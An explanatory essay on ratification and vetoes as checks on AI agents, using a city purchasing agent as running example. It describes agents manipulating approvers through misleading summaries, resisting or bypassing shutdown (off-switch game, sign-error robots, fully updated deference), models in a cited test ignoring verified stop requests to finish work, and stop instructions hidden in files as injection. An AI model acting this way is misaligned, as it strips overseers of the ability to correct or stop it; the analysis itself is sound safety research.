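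A better fallback protects her even if she can only say yes or no. If refusing meant a small two-district trial, the agent that wants ten districts could get at most six. The agent that predicts seven would get a refusal, and would learn that her ideal number is below 4.5. But she will accept almost anything if refusing means blocked roads, whether because the city's snowploughs have broken down or because the agent submitted its plan the night before a blizzard.

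Arbital gives an extreme example of a bad fallback. Under one proposal for combining people's wishes, everyone bargains, and if they can't agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out how much power this gives anyone who wants to cause harm. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell that is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For everyone else, failing to agree is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand all the resources in return for not doing harm. Yudkowsky agreed this was reason enough to reject the fallback.

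In another procedure on the same page, the project's contributors vote on the outcome that the AI predicts for everyone. The designers exclude any comparison with the fallback, so the vote shows only whether the outcome is too horrible to allow. The contributors are themselves predictions, so no real person ratifies anything. But the city could borrow the idea by asking the head of procurement whether the plan is acceptable in itself and, separately, whether it is better than the fallback. If she answers no and then yes, she is accepting the plan only because of the blizzard, and the predictor should not learn that she likes it.

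### Proposals chosen because they will pass

In the snow-clearing example, the agent described its plan honestly. An agent that summarizes its own plan can make a bad plan more likely to be ratified. If its training rewards ratified plans, it may learn to leave out whatever leads people to refuse.

*User maximization* (Yudkowsky, 2016) traces this problem to the formula that an agent maximises. Suppose an agent chooses the policy most likely to carry out the user's instructions. If those instructions are a variable in the formula, the agent can also raise its score by getting the user to give easier ones. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* argues that an advanced AI has this incentive by default whenever achieving its goal involves interacting with users or programmers. In the city, the formula "choose the plan most likely to receive a yes" rewards writing good plans, but it also rewards writing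 misleading summaries and submitting plans just before a blizzard.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows what can happen when a machine selects for outcomes in which nobody objects. An imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, resets time until it finds a future that scores well. It has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a hugely negative score. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. The device avoids the penalty because he died before he could press it.

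A system that searches for plans people would approve could find one that they would approve even though it would kill them. Yudkowsky called this problem "operator maximization" in his exchange with Christiano. Better predictions don't solve it, because the system's prediction would already be correct. Asking people for their actual approval wouldn't help either, since they would give it.

The size of the search matters. Suppose the agent considers 10,000 plans, of which ten have a disastrous flaw that is almost impossible to notice. The reviewer would accept each of these ten with 99% probability, and the best honest plan with 90%. An agent that picks the plan most likely to be accepted will pick a disastrous one every time, whereas an agent that picks at random would do so 0.1% of the time.

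One precaution is to prevent her actual answer from influencing which plan the agent chooses. The agent would choose the plan it expects her to rate highest after careful study, commit to it, and only then ask her. It would get no reward if she said yes. A separate system could write the summary, so that the agent that chose the plan doesn't also control how she sees it. Bostrom suggests a similar precaution for oracles, in which people build several with slightly different code and information, keep them from communicating, and look at an answer only if all of them agree. The oracles could agree on the true answer more easily than on a misleading one, since there are many ways to mislead someone.

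Choosing the plan with the highest predicted rating is still a search for approval, and it could select a plan with a flaw that she would miss even after a whole day of study. Christiano's second learner, which looks for reasons to challenge a proposal, is meant for this situation, but it helps only if it can find the flaw and explain it to her.

Even an accurate summary can sway the person asked to ratify a predicted choice, and Bostrom warns that a superintelligent oracle skilled at manipulation might need very little communication to control people. This is a reason to keep summaries short and standardised, but a short summary is more likely to omit what matters.

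### When a refusal leads to another try

If the designers can submit a new plan after every refusal, the judge may eventually approve a bad one. Arbital warns against a project that takes a dozen tries at defining humanity's extrapolated volition. Needing that many would suggest something was extremely wrong with the method. The version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden from the judge.

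A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a team's method is equally likely to be sound or broken. Half of a sound method's plans are good, and none of a broken method's are. The judge accepts every good plan and rejects 90% of the bad ones. If the judge accepts the first plan, it has a 77% chance of being good. If the first acceptance comes on the third plan, the chance is 53%, and on the twelfth it is about 0.2%. The chance falls because each rejection makes it more likely that the method is broken, and a broken method's plans are accepted only by mistake.

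With these numbers, a yes stops being good evidence at about three tries, but a different starting assumption would change that number. The head of procurement can safely allow more tries if the agent learns from her reasons and she can see what it changed. She should be more suspicious if the agent only changes the wording.

A limit on tries works only if people respect it. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a sensible team whose judge keeps refusing. The team fears that a rival will soon launch something known to be far worse than extinction. It concludes that the judge is probably malfunctioning, which is reasonable but wrong, and launches its AI with the judge disabled. A more reckless team might remove the judge just because it was sure it was right.

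The agenda-setter model suggests that such pressure would also affect a judge who remained in place. The approaching rival makes the fallback worse, so the judge could reasonably accept a plan she would otherwise refuse.

The team could reduce the risk of wrongly blaming the judge by testing her beforehand on plans whose quality it already knows. If she wrongly refuses 10% of good plans, and her mistakes are independent, she would refuse three good plans in a row only 0.1% of the time. The city could use old contracts for this test. A team choosing among plans for humanity's future would have no such known cases, so it would find it much harder to tell a faulty judge from a bad plan.

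### A judge who shares the designers' mistake

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* also considers a judge who works exactly as intended and still approves a terrible plan. The judge is an extrapolated version of a person called Steve, not Steve himself. If the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, their procedure may produce a mind that is not really Steve. This mind understands everything that went wrong, but it knows that it didn't come from a human and is uncomfortable interfering with human projects, so it approves whatever the designers propose.

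A present-day judge avoids this failure because nobody has to extrapolate her. But giving the real Steve a veto doesn't solve the whole problem, because he works on the project and would not have joined if he had understood what was wrong with its goal. The AI has no reason to object either, since the mistake is part of the definition of its goal.

Designers can make this worse by how they choose the judge. The post discusses a rule that the extrapolated judge must approve of the procedure that produced it. This rule excludes any judge who can see a flaw in the procedure. If the AI's goal depends on the same flawed assumption as the procedure, the rule has removed the judges who would have stopped the launch. The city would make the same mistake if it let only admirers of its purchasing agent review the agent's plans.

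The post compares the judge to a seatbelt, which helps a sensible driver but is dangerous to one who thinks it prevents all injuries. It doesn't argue against having a judge, but a judge who catches technical faults might make matters worse if that lets a team succeed in building an AI with a terrible goal.

Reviewers from outside the project are less likely to share its assumptions. Suppose three outsiders each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, and any one of them can stop the plan. They would catch the flaw 87.5% of the time. But if each also wrongly refuses 10% of good plans, about 27% of good plans would be refused. The city can accept that if a refusal means another week of drafting. If all three would miss the same flaw, however, adding more reviewers like them won't help.

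## Vetoes and the agent's reasons to wait for them

A veto causes less delay than ratification because an order goes through unless the head of procurement objects in time. But the veto protects the city only if she notices the order, reaches it before the deadline and recognises what is wrong with it.

### Silence lets the order through

Suppose the agent posts the most valuable 1% of its purchases, about 27 a day, and pays for each after 24 hours unless she objects. At ten minutes each, the notices would take her about four and a half hours a day. If she sees 90% of them in time, reads half of those carefully, and recognises 80% of the bad orders she reads, she will stop 36% of the bad orders posted. If the city posted fewer orders and she carefully read every notice she saw, she would stop 72%. The city should count the time limit in working hours, because otherwise an order posted on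 Friday evening would go through on Saturday evening.

The right time limit depends on how hard an order is to undo. If the supplier takes laptops back within 30 days, she has an extra month to change her mind. The city could allow a day for goods it can return and several weeks for contracts it can leave only at a price. It could require ratification for anything it could never undo, such as the fifty-year lease.

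Silence is also weak evidence that she approves. Suppose she would refuse 5% of the posted orders, but reads only one notice in ten and stops every bad order she reads about. About 4.5% of the orders that go through are ones she would have refused. If the predictor records each of them as a yes, it will learn to place more orders like them.

### The off-switch game

An agent that can place an order without posting it, or split it into parts too small to post, needs some reason to wait for a veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the choice of whether to wait. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act immediately. It can announce the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

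Let u be the action's value to the person, with 0 for switching off. If she judges perfectly, she allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Without her, the robot can do no better than max(E[u], 0). The gain from deferring to her is therefore

E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. The robot has no reason to resist being switched off, because she will use the switch only when stopping is better. This reasoning depends on her choice reflecting u. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to wait for her.

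In the city, the agent might want to move the ambulances to a new garage. It gives the move a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the head of procurement and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Moving them without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and dropping the idea is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because she allows the good move and stops the bad one. If the agent later learns enough to put the chances at 99% and 1%, moving them immediately is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so the gain from waiting falls from 6 to 0.2.

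| Chance that the move is good | Act immediately | Drop the idea | Wait for someone who never errs | Wait for someone who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | about 9.4 |

The last column assumes that she wrongly stops 5% of good moves and wrongly allows 5% of bad ones. At 99% confidence, the agent then does better by not waiting, because blocking good moves would lose more value than catching the rare bad one would save. The game also assumes that delay does no harm. If delay lowered the city's payoff by more than 0.2, the agent would have no reason to wait, even for a perfect judge.

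The game also assumes that the person always answers. If silence counts as consent and she looks at only some of the notices, waiting is worth less. In the 60% case with a perfect judge, waiting is better than dropping the idea only if she looks at more than a quarter of the notices.

### Why better predictions weaken the veto

With these payoffs and a 5% error rate, the agent stops waiting once it is more than 97.4% sure that the move is good. The threshold is 99.5% if she errs 1% of the time and 88.9% if she errs 20% of the time. An agent using the formula from the barrel example would pass the 97.4% threshold after 38 approvals in a row.

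A veto that rests on the agent's uncertainty therefore becomes weaker as the agent's predictions improve. This is a problem for agents that act on predicted approval, since their designers are trying to improve those predictions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But a car that was wrongly confident would use the same reasoning to deny an adult the switch.

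The kind of mistakes people make also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and give the chance that someone allows an action worth u as 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 2, she would wrongly stop the +10 move only 0.7% of the time and would almost never allow the −20 one. Even at 99% confidence, the agent should then wait, because waiting would be worth about 9.8.

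Later versions of the game relax its assumptions about people. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) assumes that the person acts rationally with a fixed probability, much as in the table. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch.

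Designers could try to preserve the veto by making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gives the robot more reason to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. An agent that treats its knowledge of fifty garages as mostly noise will often propose the wrong one. The researchers recommend that designers represent the uncertainty accurately, which means accepting a weaker veto wherever the agent knows what people want.

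### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the person lacks some of the robot's information, the robot may have reason to bypass them, even if they are perfectly rational and share its goals.

In their example, an assistant has some code that will delete a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs for running the code:

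| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which type of code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, which is worth 1.75. Running older code carries little risk, and when the assistant asks, the user can infer that the code is the newer, dangerous type.

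In this model, an agent that knows everything the person knows never needs to wait, and a person who knows everything the agent knows can always have the final say. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the agent wait less. In another version of the example, the assistant always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, its best plan is to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. So the city can't assume that better reports to the head of procurement will make its agent more willing to wait for her.

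Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff in such a model may not capture everything the person wants. The user might prefer to keep control of her files even if asking every time gives slightly worse results.

### Learning what she wants without yielding

The off-switch game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

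For example, the agent might be sure that the head of procurement wants either the cheapest suppliers or the most local ones, and think each equally likely. A compromise between the two is worth 50. If she stops the agent and does the buying herself, the result is worth 80 by either standard, which is better than the compromise. But the agent can get a result worth 95 if it blocks her veto, reads her old emails to find out which standard is right, and buys accordingly. Its uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to learn from her but not to give up control, and it has a reason to resist her now if it expects to learn enough later.

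Designers can't easily fix this by making the agent believe that the human's behaviour reveals nothing about what she wants. Her veto is also behaviour, so the agent would then have no reason to heed it.

If one of the two standards really is what she wants, she might be better off with an agent that refuses to stop. The danger is that she really wants something the agent has never considered. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, pointing out that it isn't sure which colour they like. It asks them, learns that they like red, and goes ahead with making red paperclips.

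The article also includes a short debate between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper on the off-switch game. Russell objected that the AI in such examples is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. An agent that starts with weak assumptions would learn gradually, act cautiously and ask permission. It would also announce any plan to block the veto while it kept observing, if that might do any harm, and let people stop it. He added that an agent whose final estimate of human preferences was off by 0.1% could still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

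Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thought every learning rule that anyone knows how to state would end up far from what people value. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to stop, but that wouldn't enable people to stop an AI whose rule turned out to be wrong.

According to the article, the crux is whether an agent could form a wrong picture of people's preferences that no evidence would correct. Russell's defence works only if the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. Cohen and colleagues' imitator has a similar requirement, which they call unrealistic in many settings. A veto is most valuable when an agent has left out something important, and a defence that assumes nothing important is missing offers little protection in that case.

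### An agent with a sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error can have this effect. In its example, a bold action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, who knows which, while a cautious action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error that leads the robot to value the −50 outcome at +54. If they did, the robot takes the bold action whatever she says. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5% of all cases and lowers the average value to her by 2.5, which is more than she can gain in the other 95%.

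An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, since the faulty robot sees no reason to stop. But if the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the cautious action and switch the robot off if it disobeys. This strategy is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average.

The improvement disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. If the programmers offer it a large reward for stopping, it stops even when nothing is wrong. They could instead give it a reward equal to what it expected to gain by continuing. In Carey's example, this works if the robot gets slightly less reward by avoiding the switch than by not avoiding it, and fails if it gets slightly more.

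Carey also considers a defence that Hadfield-Menell and Russell helped develop. The robot obeys for a trial period while it tests how well its model predicts the person's orders. If the model does badly, the robot obeys from then on. But if the robot can't tell two actions apart, it may score perfectly in the test and still take the wrong one afterwards. Suppose the city's agent records both "cancel" and "postpone" as "not now". It could predict every such order correctly and then postpone contracts she wanted to cancel.

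Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is less worried about agents ignoring a stop order. He argues that an urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes would probably give it weight. He gives the example of his dog, which would prefer to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. He thinks that arguments for catastrophic resistance to shutdown need the further assumption that agents are badly confused about what people want or largely unconcerned with it. This is a reasonable objection to claims that such resistance is likely, but Carey's robot is badly confused about what people want.

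### Vetoes that bind

Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. In the city, the bank could hold every large payment for 24 hours and cancel it if the head of procurement says to. The agent would be unable to release the money. *The Law of Stop* (2026) similarly recommends that regulation rely on limited permissions and external controls that don't need the agent's cooperation where nobody can be sure that the agent will stop.

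With a binding veto, the agent must also follow her mistaken decisions. In the 99% case, if she errs 5% of the time, waiting lowers the average result from 9.7 to about 9.4. In return, the veto protects against errors in the agent's own estimate. If the true chance of a good move is only 60%, waiting is worth 5.3 and acting is worth −2, so the veto gains 7.3. Waiting is therefore better on average if more than about 4% of the agent's 99% estimates should have been 60%. The agent is a poor judge of how often that happens, but the city could estimate it from random spot-checks of confident predictions.

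External controls don't remove the agent's incentive to get around them. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that considers its goal settled and expects no benefit from correction will see only drawbacks in a human veto. Even a goal of improving people's welfare may not protect the veto, because the agent can make people less likely to use it while doing them no harm. If an agent maximised the total welfare of 500,000 residents, the loss to one misled official would hardly affect its score. The veto could then be "intact in form and idle in force". Clark accepts that an agent that is truly uncertain about its goal may prefer to keep the veto, and that researchers dispute how common settled goals are.

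The city's agent could also get around a binding veto by splitting orders, unless the bank added up related payments. As with ratification, someone other than the agent should write the notices.

Other researchers try to change the agent's goals so that it has no reason to interfere. Adjusting its rewards alone may not be enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can meet all the usual requirements for accepting correction in every environment where the agent can tamper with its own reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes separating the agent's preferences about shutdown from its other preferences, so that a stronger preference for a contract wouldn't strengthen its preference for staying on.

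The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that agents should have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. They would then have no reason to give up anything to avoid shutdown and run longer. Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to have such preferences while collecting coins in a grid world. Thorstad points out that an agent trained to be neutral about length chooses at random between long and short runs, even when a long one would achieve much more. If a short run is worth 1 and a long one 100, it averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent would get 100.

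*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also criticises Thornley's approach for reducing performance, and proposes converting an existing goal into one that makes the agent accept updates and shutdown. The conversion relies on the original goal to keep people informed enough to know when to intervene, so an agent could obey every stop order and still never tell the head of procurement about the contract she would want to stop.

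### Whose stop order counts

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven recent language models respond to a stop request in the middle of a task. The researchers inserted requests at different points in recorded programming sessions and gave the models a way to check whether each request came from the authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on three sets of tasks, and the highest rate for a single model on one set was 11.7%. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often to finish the work.

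Most models were less likely to comply with stop requests when they had no way to check them, but a model that complies readily may also obey requests it should ignore. The researchers hid stop requests of this second kind in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4% of the ordinary unverified requests on the same set of tasks, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones. Fable 5 stopped for only one hidden request, but failed to comply with 23% of the ordinary ones.

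A binding veto therefore needs a reliable way to identify who is using it. If the city's agent stopped whenever it read an instruction to stop, a supplier could block a rival's contract by writing in its own bid that the head of procurement had cancelled the tender.

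## How people decide when asked to approve

Ratification and vetoes protect the city only if the head of procurement recognises bad requests. Some of the most detailed figures on how people handle such requests come from Claude Code's manual mode, in which the agent asks the user for permission before it runs a command. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%.

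### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a command they should refuse. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission prompts. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

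The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it picked the moment of the swap at random, so part of this decline could reflect differences between testers. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them fastest from the start.

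People also added little to the classifier. It let 116 commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. If human mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it published these results in the article announcing auto mode as the default on some plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made auto mode the default on every plan. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his weblog that constant approval requests wear people out, but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

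The testers weren't protecting their own files. A real user might read a command more carefully if it could delete a week of her work, but she might also be in more of a hurry. Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

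The classifier looked weaker in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic warned that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. The August article still advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves.

### Approval rate and detection rate

The approval rate is the share of all requests that people approve. The detection rate is the share of bad requests that they reject. A high approval rate reveals almost nothing about detection unless one also knows how many requests were bad. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests are bad:

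| Reviewer | Approval rate | Bad requests caught | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 97% | 30 | 0 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 97% | about 1 | about 29 |
| Catches 13.6% of bad requests and refuses 2.7% of good ones | 97% | about 4 | about 26 |

Anthropic's 97% approval rate could therefore occur whether users read every request carefully or read none of them. The company suggests that many users approve by reflex, and the 13.6% detection rate is much stronger evidence of this than the approval rate.

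The 97% also excludes requests that people never see because they have turned off the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt gave users too little information to judge the command; some reports involved both problems.

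Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan comes at a natural pause, in language the user can compare with what she wanted. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, because many who rejected one may have wanted a different approach, and nobody has published how many bad plans users accepted.

If the city knew how well the head of procurement detects bad orders, it could correct what her refusals seem to show. Let b be the share of orders that are bad, d the share of bad orders she refuses, and f the share of good orders she refuses. Her total refusal rate is r = b × d + (1 − b) × f, which gives

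b = (r − f) / (d − f).

Suppose she refuses 3% of the orders she reviews, including 40% of the bad ones (d) and 1% of the good ones (f). Then the share of bad orders, b, is 0.02/0.39, or about 5.1%, so the agent makes more bad purchases than her refusal rate suggests. If she refuses at random, d equals f and the formula gives 0/0, because her refusals carry no information about the orders.

### What a careless yes teaches the predictor

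Poor detection also makes a reviewer's decisions poor training data for the agent's predictor. The third reviewer in the table approves about 26 of the 30 bad requests. Her approval lowers the chance that a request is bad only from 3% to 2.7%, and a predictor trained on her answers would learn that she approves bad requests about 86% of the time. This accurately forecasts her next click, but an approval-directed agent needs a forecast of her considered judgment.

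People know that their attention to permission requests varies. In the survey of 115 software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The paper recommends that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may reflect fatigue.

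The city could label each answer with how she gave it. An approval she gives after spending a day with the file should carry far more weight in training than one she gives four seconds after the notice appears.

### How many bad requests people catch

Other experiments have found higher detection rates than Anthropic did. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes, since 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would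 welcome.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, looked at requests that seem harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the file contains raw invoice rows. Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them bad, with one of four displays:

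| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging it better is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from about 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to about four points more. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they did no better with that display than with the plain log. The order for paving stones that makes the city dependent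 on one quarry would be such a case.

With the short description, Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of bad requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two studies differed in many ways, but the proportion of bad requests probably matters a great deal. Half of the volunteers' requests were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones.

People who rarely find what they are looking for stop looking sooner, and they are more likely to miss it when it is there. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among pictures of other objects, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

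The city can't apply these percentages directly, because judging a contract is different from searching a picture. But if only 5% of the agent's purchases are bad, experiments in which 39% or 50% of requests are bad probably overstate the share of bad purchases the head of procurement would catch.

### Errors that look like finished work

People catch a bad request more easily when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't reveal. Participants readily noticed the failures but often missed the hidden defects, often with high confidence. Many did check the work, but with generic tests that couldn't have exposed the problem.

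In earlier interviews by the same team, one user recalled that finding out an AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". The head of procurement might react the same way once the laptops start breaking, but wouldn't on seeing the order form.

Better explanations of what an agent did may speed up review without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to do several tasks with a web-browsing agent that shows a running account of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully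 improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

People who accepted wrong answers in these studies often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A purchasing agent that reports comparing six suppliers and checking three references could similarly reassure the head of procurement, even if it compared them on the wrong product.

### Seeing the prediction first

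Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

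This is a serious problem for ratification, because the agent's draft is itself a suggestion. If she reads that the agent expects her to choose a particular garage, her approval may be partly caused by the prediction it is supposed to test.

People don't always defer, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public, and participants in both groups discounted correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The head of procurement could therefore also refuse good plans because a machine wrote them, and those refusals would mislead the predictor too.

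Small details of the procedure can change what people decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Suppose the city asks for a written reason with every refusal, because reasons help the predictor learn, but accepts a yes with one click. This would make refusals more informative but less frequent. Asking for a sentence with every answer would remove the imbalance, but it would take some of her time.

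### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down three things good oversight needs: attention, knowledge of the work and a willingness to doubt. They build on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that as a machine does more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation, yet must still take over when the machine fails.

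Claude Code's auto mode works this way. It returns control to the user after repeatedly blocking the agent's actions. At that point, something unusual may be happening, and the user may not have looked at a command for hours.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves confident, easily skimmed summaries. If developers treat her approvals as evidence of success, training produces more such summaries, which make careless approval even easier. Agents trained on real approvals are especially exposed to this loop.

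Some direct evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction, and found that the share in which doctors detected at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may account for part of the drop. In programming, *Let the Agent Do It?* cites work by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents initially completed more of their tasks but understood the code less well. These students failed to learn a skill rather than losing one, and a new procurement officer who has only reviewed an agent's orders could have the same problem.

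Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- People will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adapt.
- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reader, and still need an alert person to read them. No display prevents exhaustion after a long session.
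- Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences can't be the solution if the people giving the preferences have stopped paying attention.

The reply about explanations has the best support, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a better display raised confidence more than accuracy. The claim about lasting damage has weaker support. Much of the evidence shows people relying on a machine during a single session, so it doesn't show that they become worse overseers over the years. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test could be ordinary tiredness that would go away after a night's sleep.

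Anthropic's results also suggest another objection. If a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and a person catches 13.6%, it may be better to remove people from routine approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks, but only for properties that don't need human judgment. Their argument still applies to the decisions left to people, because an overseer who no longer handles routine cases gets even less practice.

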